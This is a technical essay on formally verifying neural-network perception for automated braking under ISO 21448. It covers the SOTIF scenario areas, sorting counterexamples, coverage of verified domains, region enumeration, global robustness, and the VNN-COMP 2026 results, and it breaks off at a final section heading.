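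However, one encoded family contains intensities and combinations that nobody has tested. The thickened haze triangle includes a density of 0.17 with a haze grey of 0.74 and a particular noise pattern, which no one has photographed. In the wildfire study, testing ten values of each of the four parameters would take 10,000 runs for every background and still leave gaps between the values. Refaeli and colleagues used conventional random testing to choose the lowest fire intensity in their box, as one that the detector classified satisfactorily. The verifier still found failures on 212 backgrounds at or above that intensity.

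The reply works for unexpected inputs that fall within a family. No family built from haze, blur and camera angle includes a car on a trailer, seen backwards and at the wrong height, however wide its parameter ranges.

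## What does a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result move between the areas?

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network labels one particular sign "no vehicle" at every haze density up to 0.3. A car later passes this sign in haze of density 0.17. No engineer wrote that scenario down and no test driver encountered it, but the proof already establishes which label the network will give. Whether the scenario counts as known under ISO 21448 depends on what "known" means, which the standard does not settle.

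### Two readings of "known"

A scenario can be "known" in two senses. It may be *identified*, meaning that it is described in a list, a database or a test plan, or the system's response in it may be *established* by a test, an analysis or a proof. Normally the two go together, because engineers list a scenario and then run it. But a proof also establishes the response in scenarios that nobody has listed, such as the November drive, which is therefore known only in the second sense. A scenario can also be identified well before the response is established. For example, "sign in front of low sun" can be on an expert's list for months before anyone tests it.

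ISO 21448 defines 34 terms in clause 3, but "known scenario" is not one of them. The closest wording is in two notes, according to which an insufficiency of specification or performance can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". These notes concern weaknesses of the system, not scenarios. For example, a developer can know that a classifier performs poorly in haze without having listed any scenario on a hazy road.

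The wording elsewhere suggests that "known" means "identified". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* bases the distinction between known and unknown on prior knowledge about a scenario's occurrence in operation, which a developer can have without knowing how the car would respond. Clause 10 is titled "Evaluation of known scenarios", and if "known" meant that the response was already established, there would be little left to evaluate. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that went out for voting, this clause was still titled "Evaluation of known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)". The draft also gave "previously unknown hazardous scenarios" as a reason to modify a function, where the published text has "hazardous scenarios identified during the SOTIF activities". The drafters apparently treated identifying a scenario as making it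 known.

The four areas support reading "known" as "established". Classifying a scenario as "known, not hazardous" requires knowing that it is not hazardous. If "known" only means "identified", a listed but untested scenario belongs in area 1 or area 2, but nobody can say which.

ISO's definitions do not settle how precisely someone must describe a scenario to identify it. Birkemeyer and colleagues distinguish *logical* scenarios, which contain ranges, from *concrete* ones, which fix every value. Their example of a logical scenario is a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. If writing down a range identifies every concrete scenario in it, then an engineer identified the November drive when she wrote "haze up to 0.3". However, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the specification that the standard replaced, allows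 one use case to include both known and unknown scenarios. Describing a class as broad as a use case therefore does not make every member known, but a logical scenario with numerical limits is much narrower, so the same may not be true of it.

The text favours "identified", but not by enough to rule "established" out, and an assessor could reasonably hold either.

### What can move while the system stays the same

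We assume for now, though it does not always hold, that the proved property suffices for safety, so that a car whose network labels the sign "no vehicle" does not brake for it. We also assume that the proof covers the whole scenario, including every sensor variation that can occur in it.

Let H be the set of scenarios that are hazardous for this car, and K the set of known scenarios. Area 1 is then everything in K but not in H, area 2 is the overlap of K and H, area 3 is everything in H but not in K, and area 4 is everything in neither set. H depends on the network, the brakes, the other components and the threshold for hazardous behaviour. A verifier doesn't change the network's weights, so running it leaves H unchanged but can add scenarios to K. A scenario can therefore move from area 4 to area 1 or from area 3 to area 2, but no verification result can move it from hazardous to not hazardous.

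A proof can only move scenarios from area 4 to area 1. Let P be the set of scenarios that the proof covers. Under the assumptions above, P and H have no member in common, so nothing in P was ever in area 3. The proof therefore removes nothing from area 3, but it does narrow down where area 3 can lie, because area 3 must be outside P as well as outside K.

A counterexample can move a scenario from area 3 to area 2, provided that it corresponds to a real scenario in which the car brakes. An inconclusive result, such as a timeout, moves nothing, because it shows only that the computing budget ran out. The scenarios involved may or may not be harmless. Recording a timeout as "no counterexample found" makes it look like weak evidence of safety, while counting it as a failure, as a precaution, treats the scenarios as unsafe. Neither is a correct statement about the scenarios. A longer run, or splitting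 the input set into smaller pieces, may still determine whether a scenario is in H, which doesn't depend on the verification result.

The two readings of "known" give these moves:

| Result for an unchanged system | "Known" means identified | "Known" means response established |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, unlisted scenario | stays in 4 | 4 → 1 |
| Proof, listed but untested scenario | stays in 1 | 4 → 1 |
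| Valid counterexample, unlisted scenario | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Valid counterexample, listed but untested scenario | stays in 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Inconclusive result | no move | no move |

If "known" means identified, a proof does not move any scenario between areas. The November drive, for example, stays in area 4 until somebody describes it. A counterexample moves an unlisted scenario under either meaning of "known", because an engineer has to describe the scenario to show that the counterexample is valid. If the scenario was listed but untested, the counterexample may only correct its recorded area. For example, the developers may have optimistically put "sign in front of low sun" in area 1 when it had belonged in area 2 since they listed it.

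### Relabelling, or knowledge that tests cannot give

Arguably, a proof that moves a scenario from area 4 to area 1 only changes its label. Both areas are harmless, so the car that passes the sign in November is as safe as it would have been without the proof. In 2019 ISO mentioned area 4 only for completeness, which suggests that the standard isn't meant to address harmless scenarios nobody has thought of.

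Like a proof, a test drive on which nothing goes wrong leaves the car unchanged and at most moves scenarios from area 4 to area 1. If this relabelling were worthless, most successful testing would be worthless too. The 2019 specification counted growth of area 1 as progress, since one of its goals was to "maximize or maintain" that area.

A proof covers every input in a domain, including those nobody has tested. ISO/IEC use the term *stability criterion* for a rule that decides whether the output stays the same throughout a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". Testing can't establish this, because even the neighbourhood of a single crop contains far more images than anyone could test. A developer with a proof can therefore say that the proved set contains no hazardous scenario, whereas a clean test record shows only that none has been found so far.

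ISO/IEC allow a stability criterion to be used only if somebody already knows the right answer throughout the domain. This condition is easy to meet for a sign in light haze, which is still a sign, but much harder to meet for an image crop in which something may or may not be a cyclist.

The value of a proof that covers every input in a set also depends on whether the set could plausibly have contained unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3). DeepCert's haze proofs revealed nothing that the tests had missed, whereas the wildfire verifier found failures where random testing had suggested there were none. Nobody could have known in advance which study would find new failures. This is the best reply to the sceptic, because the relabelled scenarios look harmless only after someone has checked them.

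### Sorting the counterexamples in the running example

In the example, the verifier returns 820 proofs, 130 counterexamples and 50 inconclusive results for the 1,000 recorded crops. These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented.

The 820 proofs move little between the areas. The developers had already listed and tested the recorded signs, so these are in area 1 on either reading. The proofs add every image within two brightness steps of the recordings, but most of those images would show the same sign from the same spot with different sensor noise. Such a small set will rarely contain all the frames of a scenario that nobody had thought of.

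The 130 counterexamples need more work because each is a list of pixel values, not yet a scenario. Engineers have to find out whether a real camera can produce the image, whether it can do so inside the ODD, and whether the car then brakes.

With more than two labels, the developers could have avoided some of this work by ruling out only the dangerous mistakes. Mistaking a sign for a tree, for example, does not stop the car. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe *targeted robustness*, a proof that one specific wrong label cannot occur within the radius. Their example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, and the property rules out only the mistake between fast and slow. The running example has only two labels, so every change of label is dangerous.

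**Can a real camera produce the image?** The verifier calculates with real numbers, so engineers should first round each counterexample to the camera's brightness steps and run the network again. Some of the wrong labels may disappear. A harder question is whether real noise would produce the pattern of changes. In the earlier example of a single weighted sum, with a score of 0.5 and absolute weights that add up to 80, the most harmful pattern within the radius flips the label. If the 4,096 weights are equal in size and ordinary noise moves each pixel independently by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 steps, all equally likely, the changes mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the score is then about 0.007, so the drop of 0.5 that flips the label is some 70 standard deviations away, and no fleet will ever encounter it from this noise.

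Disturbances that shift many pixels together do not cancel out in this way. A shorter exposure darkens the whole crop, and a smear on the windscreen brightens one corner of it. Engineers can therefore compare each counterexample with the recorded crop and check whether the difference looks like exposure, a smear, compression or another effect they can reproduce on a bench. In the 2019 specification, ISO expected developers who inject errors into a simulated sensor to explain why the error model represents the real phenomenon. Developers should also have to justify dismissing a counterexample, because "no camera would ever do that" is a claim about what can happen on the road, and area 3 consists of cases in which such claims were wrong.

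Suppose the engineers dismiss the bad images for 90 of the 130 crops as unrealistic. Those 90 neighbourhoods may still be unsafe, because the verifier stopped at one bad image in each, and another bad image in the same neighbourhood may be realistic. Together with the 50 inconclusive crops, this leaves 140 with neither a proof nor a real problem. The engineers could run the verifier again on a smaller set that contains only plausible exposures and smears.

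**Is it inside the ODD?** Of the 40 remaining counterexamples, 5 belong to signs that the test drivers filmed in snowfall heavier than the specification allows. That alone doesn't justify dropping them, because drivers will switch the function on in snow despite any warning in the owner's manual, and foreseeable misuse is a potential triggering condition under ISO 21448. If the car reliably detects such snowfall and switches the function off, the engineers can drop the 5 cases, which leaves 35.

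The engineers reproduce each of the 35 disturbances and run the complete system on the approach to the sign. In 26 cases the car does not brake, either because the wrong label lasts only a frame or two and the tracking software needs more, or because the radar detects no vehicle. In the other 9 cases it brakes harder than the developers' threshold. The standard expressly allows an acceptance criterion to use physical parameters to define when a behaviour is hazardous, so the developers can use a deceleration limit.

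| Outcome | Counterexamples | Move |
|---|---|---|
| No real camera would produce the image | 90 | none |
| Outside the ODD, function switched off | 5 | none |
| Wrong label, no hazardous braking | 26 | 4 → 1 |
| Hazardous braking | 9 | 3 → 2 |

The engineers have described and run the 26 scenarios and seen nothing hazardous, so the counterexamples have moved them to area 1, which one would expect only a proof to fill. The scenarios should still stay on file, because the network's output is wrong in each of them and only the tracker or the radar prevents the braking. If a later software version lets the tracker react after one frame, some of the 26 could become hazardous.

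The move to area 2 changes what the developers have to do about the 9 scenarios with hazardous braking. Putze and colleagues quote two conditions from clause 7 for accepting the system's response to triggering conditions. The residual risk has to be lower than the acceptance criteria, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A low average risk across the fleet does not satisfy the second condition. ISO's 2019 example is a particular structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake excessively. If one of the 9 signs stands beside a slip road on a commuter's route and the morning light regularly produces the disturbance, that commuter may face phantom braking five days a week.

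This creates an incentive not to run the verifier, since a developer who never runs it has no such known scenario to deal with. The duty to look for unknown scenarios is supposed to prevent that, but none of the binding "shall" statements in ISO 21448 requires anyone to use a verifier. Putze and colleagues note that these statements appear only in the objectives of each clause and are rather abstract.

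### Taking hazardous scenarios away

To get the 9 scenarios out of area 2, the developers have to change H by changing the car or the conditions in which it operates. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of a trajectory planner, describes the overall goal of SOTIF as improving the specification and the design so that there are fewer hazardous scenarios, known and unknown. In the 2019 specification, ISO named two ways to move scenarios from area 2 to area 1, improving the function and restricting its use or performance.

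The developers could let the car brake hard only if the radar confirms the vehicle, or limit the braking force when only the camera detects it. They could also switch the function off under certain conditions, perhaps with a monitor that checks each image while the car is driving. All of these changes can also affect scenarios that nobody has found. If the radar check prevents phantom braking at a sign that no test driver ever passed, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 4 without anyone noticing. The check can also move scenarios from area 4 to area 3, because a car that waits for the radar will brake too late for an obstacle that the radar does not detect.

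Or they could retrain the network. Grese and Pasareanu suggest amplifying the counterexamples, which means making many more images like them, and training on these. *Certified training* goes further and builds the verifier's calculation into the training. It adjusts the weights until the lowest score that the verifier computes for each training image's whole neighbourhood is right, whereas ordinary training uses only the score of the image itself. For the weighted sum, this means keeping the absolute weights small as well as raising s(x). If certified training brings the sum of the absolute weights down from 80 to 50, the sign's own score may fall from 0.5 to 0.45, but the lowest score rises from about −0.13 to about 0.06, so the verifier can now prove "no vehicle" for the whole neighbourhood.

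Smaller weights can improve the results on signs but make the network worse at detecting vehicles, because they make it less sensitive to everything, including the differences between a sign and a car. A dark car at dusk that used to score −0.1 might now score 0.05, and the network would label it "no vehicle". In the extreme case, if the network labelled every image "no vehicle", the verifier would prove all 1,000 properties within seconds, but the car would never brake for anything. Since the developers verified only signs, they could not detect the problem from the 1,000 results. They need a matching set of properties for images of vehicles, and they need to verify both sets after every round of training.

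It is slightly unclear whether retraining is a *functional modification* in ISO's sense, which is an "alteration of a functional specification". New weights that serve the same written requirement do not alter any specification. But clause 8, which has functional modifications in its title, contains a subclause on system modification, and the corresponding list from 2019 includes algorithmic improvements to recognition, where retraining surely belongs. If the developers also write down that the label must not change within 2/255 of any recorded sign, they have altered the specification, and the change meets the narrow definition too.

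Retraining also voids the 820 proofs, including those for signs it was never meant to affect. If "known" means established, the scenarios that only a proof had placed in area 1 move to area 4 when the software is updated, or to area 3 if the new network gets them wrong. Even if the second run gives more proofs, say 930, the developers might have gained 125 crops and lost 15 that the old network handled correctly. They should look at those 15 first.

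ISO's 2019 advice is that developers retest at each release every triggering condition that has led to potentially hazardous behaviour. They can reduce the scope of other tests if they have a proper rationale. Such a rationale is hard to find for a retrained network, because training can change every weight at once. Verification is more practical than driving here, since repeating 1,000 queries takes only computing time. If only the tracker changes, the proofs about the network remain valid, but the engineers have to repeat the braking runs for the 26 harmless counterexamples.

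### Where the results belong in the safety file

ISO 21448 evaluates known scenarios (clause 10) separately from unknown ones (clause 11) and requires different evidence for each. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that, under clause 10.7, the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios is not unreasonable if their probability complies with the validation targets. Clause 11.1 requires developers to demonstrate with sufficient confidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria.

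The 820 proofs fit clause 10, most naturally the part on sensing verification, because they concern signs that the developers had on file. The 26 harmless braking runs also belong there. Finding the 9 hazardous scenarios was work under clause 11, whose methods include varying scenario parameters systematically or at random to find unknown scenarios. The 9 scenarios then go to clause 8 for a remedy and after that to clause 10, where the developers test the remedy and estimate how often any remaining hazardous cases occur. The 140 undecided crops support neither clause 10 nor clause 11, so the developers have to assign them to another method in the verification and validation strategy under clause 9.

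A proof about the whole haze family is harder to assign to a clause, because it covers the densities that the test drivers recorded and all the others, including the one in November. A developer who takes "known" to mean established would put the entire proof under clause 10. One who takes it to mean identified would have to split it, with the listed densities under clause 10 and the rest under clause 11. But clause 11 concerns risk, and a proof doesn't show how often haze of density 0.17 occurs, so it can support an argument under that clause but isn't enough on its own.

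The border between the areas is not strict in practice. The 2019 specification lists noise-injection tests among the methods for both clause 10 and clause 11. A proof of local robustness is in effect a noise-injection test that covers every perturbation within a set bound, so an assessor should accept it as supporting evidence under either clause.

Developers should file each proof with its assumptions. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, under clause 13.2, developers reconsider the risk evaluation when they discover new triggering conditions in the field or when assumptions about the environment change. The haze proof depends on a formula for haze and on a particular camera behind a particular windscreen. If a car in the fleet brakes for a sign inside the proved set, the mathematics is probably fine, so the engineers should first check whether the haze, camera and windscreen still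 match the assumptions.

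## How much of real driving can a verified domain cover?

A proof about a recorded sign helps the fleet only if its cars meet images to which the proof applies. *Coverage* measures how often they do. Let X be an image that the network receives in use, drawn from the *operational profile*, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets on the road. The coverage of a verified domain D is then

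coverage(D) = P(X ∈ D).

A coverage of 0.3 means that the proofs apply to 30 per cent of the images that the network will process. Developers can also calculate coverage per scenario. This figure is lower because a four-second approach, which contains 120 images, counts as uncovered if even one of them is outside D.

### Why volume misleads

Much of the verification literature reports the share of the input space's volume that a proof covers. This share is almost uninformative for camera images. A ball of radius 2/255 is a cube with sides of 4/255, and the space of all crops is a cube with sides of 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the ball fills (4/255)^4,096 of that space, or about 10^−7,391. The 820 proved balls of the running example together fill about 10^−7,388.

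Natural images also fill almost none of the cube, so that is less hopeless than it looks. Nearly all of the cube looks like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in most photographs have similar brightness. Suppose that in every road crop at least 90 per cent of the pixels differ by less than 0.1 from the pixel to their left. If every pixel value were random, each pixel would have at most a 20 per cent chance of being that close to its left neighbour, so the images that qualify make up less than 10^−2,000 of the cube.

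A domain of negligible volume could therefore contain every picture a car will ever take. Conversely, a proof that the network labels static "no vehicle" might cover more than 99 per cent of the cube without covering any images from a road.

### Counting fresh images

To estimate coverage, the developers draw 10,000 fresh road crops at random from the fleet's recordings and compare each with the centres of the 820 proved balls. A crop lies in the verified domain if its largest pixel difference from at least one centre is no more than 2/255. This takes 8.2 million comparisons and no further proofs. In the invented example, 12 crops lie in the verified domain, so the estimated coverage is 0.12 per cent.

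With so few hits, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.21 per cent, assuming the crops are independent. If all 12 hits came from one night drive, they would count for little more than a single observation. The recordings also have to follow the operational profile, because a sample from July only estimates coverage for July.

The verifier succeeded on 820 of the 1,000 recorded crops, and this 82 per cent success rate is easy to mistake for coverage. Researchers call the corresponding figure on a test set *certified accuracy*, the share of test images whose label is correct and provably stays correct within the radius. The success rate estimates how often the verifier would succeed on a new crop. Coverage is the probability that an existing proof already applies to that crop, and here it is almost 700 times smaller.

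More recordings would increase coverage, but slowly. If coverage grew in proportion to the number of proofs, full coverage would take about 683,000 balls. The real number would be far higher, because new recordings increasingly fall into existing balls while rare images stay uncovered.

Sensor noise alone can push a second picture of the same scene out of the ball, so the ball is large enough only for a camera with very little noise. Suppose that the difference between two frames at each pixel independently follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one brightness step. One pixel then stays within the ball's limit of two steps about 95 per cent of the time, but the probability that all 4,096 pixels do so is about 10^−83. If the standard deviation is half a step, that probability is 77 per cent.

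Movement causes even larger changes. Where the black border of a sign meets its white face, a shift of one pixel can change the brightness by 0.7, about 90 times the radius. An image of the same sign from a metre further back is a completely different point in the cube. The 12 hits are therefore more likely to be crops with hardly any contrast, such as unlit signs at night, where nearly every pixel is close to black.

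### What the distances between classes show

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images are in four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and a selection of larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet). For each image they searched for the closest training image *of a different class*, using the same largest-pixel-difference measure as the balls above. The smallest distances they found were these:

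| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The team had to exclude three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture, and Restricted ImageNet needed a similar clean-up. The distance between training images is three to seven times the usual radius in the first three datasets and 36 times in the fourth.

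The measurements come from research on training, where networks that resist small changes tend to be less accurate. Some researchers had argued that this trade-off was unavoidable, but Yang and colleagues proved that it is avoidable in principle if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, because a classifier can then be perfectly accurate and keep its label within a radius r of every image. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applied the idea to reliability assessment, but it mistakenly gives r, rather than the full separation 2r, as three to seven times the usual radius.

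Class separation makes the labels in a verified domain more likely to be correct. If road images are separated in the same way, a ball around a recorded image of a sign will hardly ever contain a real picture of a car.

The smallest distance between classes does not determine how many fresh images fall into the balls. Coverage depends on the distance from a fresh image to the nearest recorded image of *any* class, which the table does not give. Every test image could be an exact copy of a training image, which would give 100 per cent coverage, or lie 0.5 away from all of them, which would give zero, and the smallest distance between classes could be the same in both cases. The table shows only that a fresh picture of a sign must fall into a ball around a recorded sign to be covered.

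*OCCAM* (2024) later found that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, are typically well separated in the feature spaces of three trained networks. These distances again compare different classes, and they are measured between features computed by a network, so they cannot show whether one crop lies within 2/255 of another in pixels.

### Dividing the input space into regions

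The balls cover so little because each one starts from a recorded image. Other methods start from the whole input space, divide it into regions and label each region safe or unsafe. A network with a single input shows how they work. Let x be a brightness between 0 and 1, and let the score be

s(x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1) − 0.2,

where a positive score means "no vehicle". The middle term is a switch that opens at x = 0.5. The score is positive between 0.2 and 0.8 and negative outside.

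**Branch and bound** is the basic technique. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the score is positive for every x between 0.3 and 0.7. A crude bound adds up the worst case of each term. Since x is at least 0.3 and the switch term is at most 0.4, this gives 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.3, which is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the interval at 0.5. In the lower half the switch is closed and the score is x − 0.2, which is at least 0.1. In the upper half the switch is open and the score is 0.8 − x, which is also at least 0.1, so the whole interval is safe.

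Halving the range of each of the 4,096 pixels once would produce 2^4,096 boxes, about 10^1,233. Verifiers of image networks therefore often split on the switches instead, treating "open" and "closed" as separate cases. This works well for a small ball, where most switches cannot change, but less well for the full pixel cube, where almost all of them can.

**Counting** extends branch and bound from a yes-or-no answer to a percentage. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses a verifier to check whether each box contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and checks each half. Otherwise the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For the one-input network, three rounds of halving label 50 per cent of the range safe and 25 per cent unsafe, and leave 25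 per cent undecided around the two boundaries between safe and unsafe inputs.

The result is exact down to the chosen resolution, but computing it takes a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logic puzzle, for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm. On a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes, the exact count took almost four hours, and with five inputs it did not finish within 24 hours.

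Their faster alternative, CountingProVe, gives a statistical guarantee. It samples some violations, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, then doubles that count once for every cut. A single run can easily overestimate, so the algorithm lowers each result slightly, runs 350 times and keeps the smallest value. That value is too high only if all 350 runs were too high, which has a probability below 1 per cent. The same procedure applied to the safe inputs gives the other end of the interval.

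**Enumeration** also records where the safe regions are, which a verified domain requires. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, also from 2023, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues replace the verifier with sampling. Their method, ε-ProVe, tests 3,500 random points in a box. It labels the box safe if all the points are safe, labels it unsafe if all are unsafe, and splits it if the results are mixed. The guarantee is that if more than 0.5 per cent of a box were unsafe, the probability that all 3,500 points would miss the unsafe part is at most 0.995^3,500, or about 2 in 100 million.

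| Method | Network | Inputs | Share of the input box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 2 layers of 32 nodes | 2 | 20.78% unsafe | 234 min |
| Exact count | 2 layers of 32 nodes | 5 | no result | 24 h limit |
| CountingProVe | 2 layers of 32 nodes | 2 | 19.7–22.6% unsafe | 42 min |
| CountingProVe | 2 layers of 32 nodes | 10 | 74.25–77.23% unsafe | 300 min |
| CountingProVe | aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 2.35–5.22% unsafe | 240 min |
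| ε-ProVe | 2 layers of 32 nodes | 2 | 78.50% safe, 335 regions | 0.4 s |
| ε-ProVe | robot navigation, 2 layers of 64 nodes | 22 | 64.72% safe, 545 regions | 60.6 s |
| ε-ProVe | aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 97.47% safe, 2,462 regions | 26.9 s |

These percentages are all shares of volume. Marzari and colleagues note that the share of violations is also the probability of hitting one, but this is true only if inputs are drawn uniformly from the box. An aircraft does not meet all combinations of distance and speed equally often, so an unsafe share of 2.35 per cent could mean a violation every day or none in the system's lifetime.

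For images, the tolerance of 0.5 per cent is a serious weakness. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, as with the sensor noise in the weighted sum, so 3,500 samples would practically never find a label that flips only when all the pixels get darker together. ε-ProVe would label such a box safe, which would be correct under its definition because the unsafe part can be far smaller than 0.5 per cent of the volume. But a camera could still produce an image in that part every evening. A verified domain must contain only proved inputs, so such a box does not belong in it.

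### Working backwards from the label

*Preimage approximation* works backwards from an output, such as "no vehicle", to describe the inputs that lead to it, called the preimage. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) constructs regions that lie entirely within the preimage, so the network provably gives the required output everywhere in them.

The regions come from the same bounds a verifier uses. After one split at 0.5, the one-input network's score is x − 0.2 on the left and 0.8 − x on the right. Requiring both scores to be positive gives the safe range from 0.2 to 0.8 directly, whereas repeated halving only approaches it. In a larger network the bounds are looser and the regions smaller, so *PREMAP* (2024) repeats the procedure. It picks the most promising part, splits it on an input or a switch, computes new regions for both halves, and stops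 when the estimated volume reaches a target or the iterations run out.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) instead computes an outer approximation, which encloses the whole preimage. This could be just as useful for phantom braking, because developers with an outer approximation for "vehicle" would know that the network never gives that label to an image outside it.

Every input in an inner region provably has the required output. The size of the regions relative to the true preimage is only an estimate, because the deterministic methods have to check it by sampling as they run, which can limit how far they scale, as *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) explains. In these papers, "coverage" means that relative size, which is again a ratio of volumes. To measure coverage in the sense used here, developers would have to draw inputs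 from the road and count how many fall into the regions, as they did with the balls.

The 2023 experiments on inner regions used controllers for tasks such as parking a car and avoiding aircraft collisions, along with one classifier of handwritten digits. A digit image has 784 pixels, far fewer than a camera image of a road scene.

### Properties that hold everywhere

Global robustness would avoid the need to list regions. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between several runs of the same network. Whenever two inputs differ by at most a tolerance ε, their outputs must differ by at most a tolerance δ.

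The property always fails when applied directly to labels. As *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out, a network with two labels always has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between them, so even a tiny change can move those inputs across it. The paper therefore limits the requirement to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, meaning that the winning label scores well above the others.

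This would be the most valuable result for a camera network. Suppose a verifier proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 never alters a label the network assigns with confidence above 0.9. The developers could then run the network on 10,000 fresh crops and count the labels above that threshold. If there were 9,000, the estimated coverage would be 90 per cent, even though nobody had recorded or listed any of those images beforehand.

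Nobody can yet prove confidence-based global robustness for a camera network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that verifiers for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, while existing verifiers for confidence-based global robustness handle tens at most. Global robustness is harder to verify because the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once and about every possible input. The paper proposes a method that tracks the difference between the two copies directly, and reports that it outperforms earlier methods.

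*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead searches for the lowest confidence above which no permitted change can alter the label. Its tool, VHAGaR, computes a lower and an upper bound on this threshold. After three hours, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier. Because a gap remains, the exact threshold is unknown. The upper bound is safe to use, but it excludes some inputs that would have qualified.

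Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to an operational profile. They restrict the requirement to "meaningful" inputs, which they describe with a probabilistic program, code that generates inputs at random. Their result is a statistical bound, which states with a given confidence that violations are rarer than a given limit. This kind of bound suits driving because it weights images by how often they occur. But how well it applies to real roads depends on the program, and writing one that generates road scenes at their true frequencies would be a large project.

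### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers who want proofs about images today mostly have to rely on local robustness. The best public test of tools for verifying it is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 round. The regular track had 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent.

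The overall figure combines very different results. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system in the table above, has networks with 300 neurons and five inputs, and three tools decided all 186 of its queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. With so few inputs, a property can span a large part of the input box, and developers can divide the rest into smaller boxes and verify them one by one. Dividing each input's range into ten gives 100,000 boxes, which would take a lot of computing but is possible.

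By contrast, no tool proved any of the 45 queries in the benchmark closest to the running example. The benchmark has three networks that classify German road signs from images of 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels. They have roughly 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most or all of them restricted to two values to save computing power. Each query checks whether the label stays the same under pixel changes within a given radius, from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 queries, and the other 9 remained open. The networks for the two larger image sizes are over 95 per cent accurate on clear German signs, so their ordinary test results did not reveal this weakness.

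Training for verifiability improves the picture considerably. The competition also included networks from certified training, the method that builds the verifier's bounds into the training. Their developer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
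| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At a radius of 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. Across all six networks, 2,994 queries timed out, which amounts to more than a month of computing if each ran for its full 1,000 seconds. An accuracy of 84 per cent on small photographs would also be far too low for a braking system. Still, given the results for these networks, the 820 proofs in the running example seem optimistic but not absurd.

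The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier has achieved, because a huge network with one free input can be easier to verify than a small network with thousands of free inputs. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them let only a single pixel change.

Object detectors add another difficulty, because they have to find objects as well as name them. The competition's detector is a version of YOLOv2 with most of its image-processing part replaced by a much smaller network. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if at least one box still finds the original object after any permitted change. That would rule out a missed vehicle, but the detector could still add any number of false boxes and so report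 vehicles that aren't there.

The verifiers also produce incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues counted one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code over two months, came second with no incorrect results. A false proof would add inputs to the verified domain that do not belong there, and counting fresh crops would not reveal the error. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

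One way to deal with the large number of pixels is to let only a few physical quantities vary, as in the haze and wildfire examples. The competition has such a benchmark for camera movement, in which networks recognise indoor objects while the camera shifts or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 100 km/h travels about 93 centimetres between frames of a camera recording 30 frames per second, roughly 90,000 times as far.

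## Can a scenario inside the verified domain still be hazardous?

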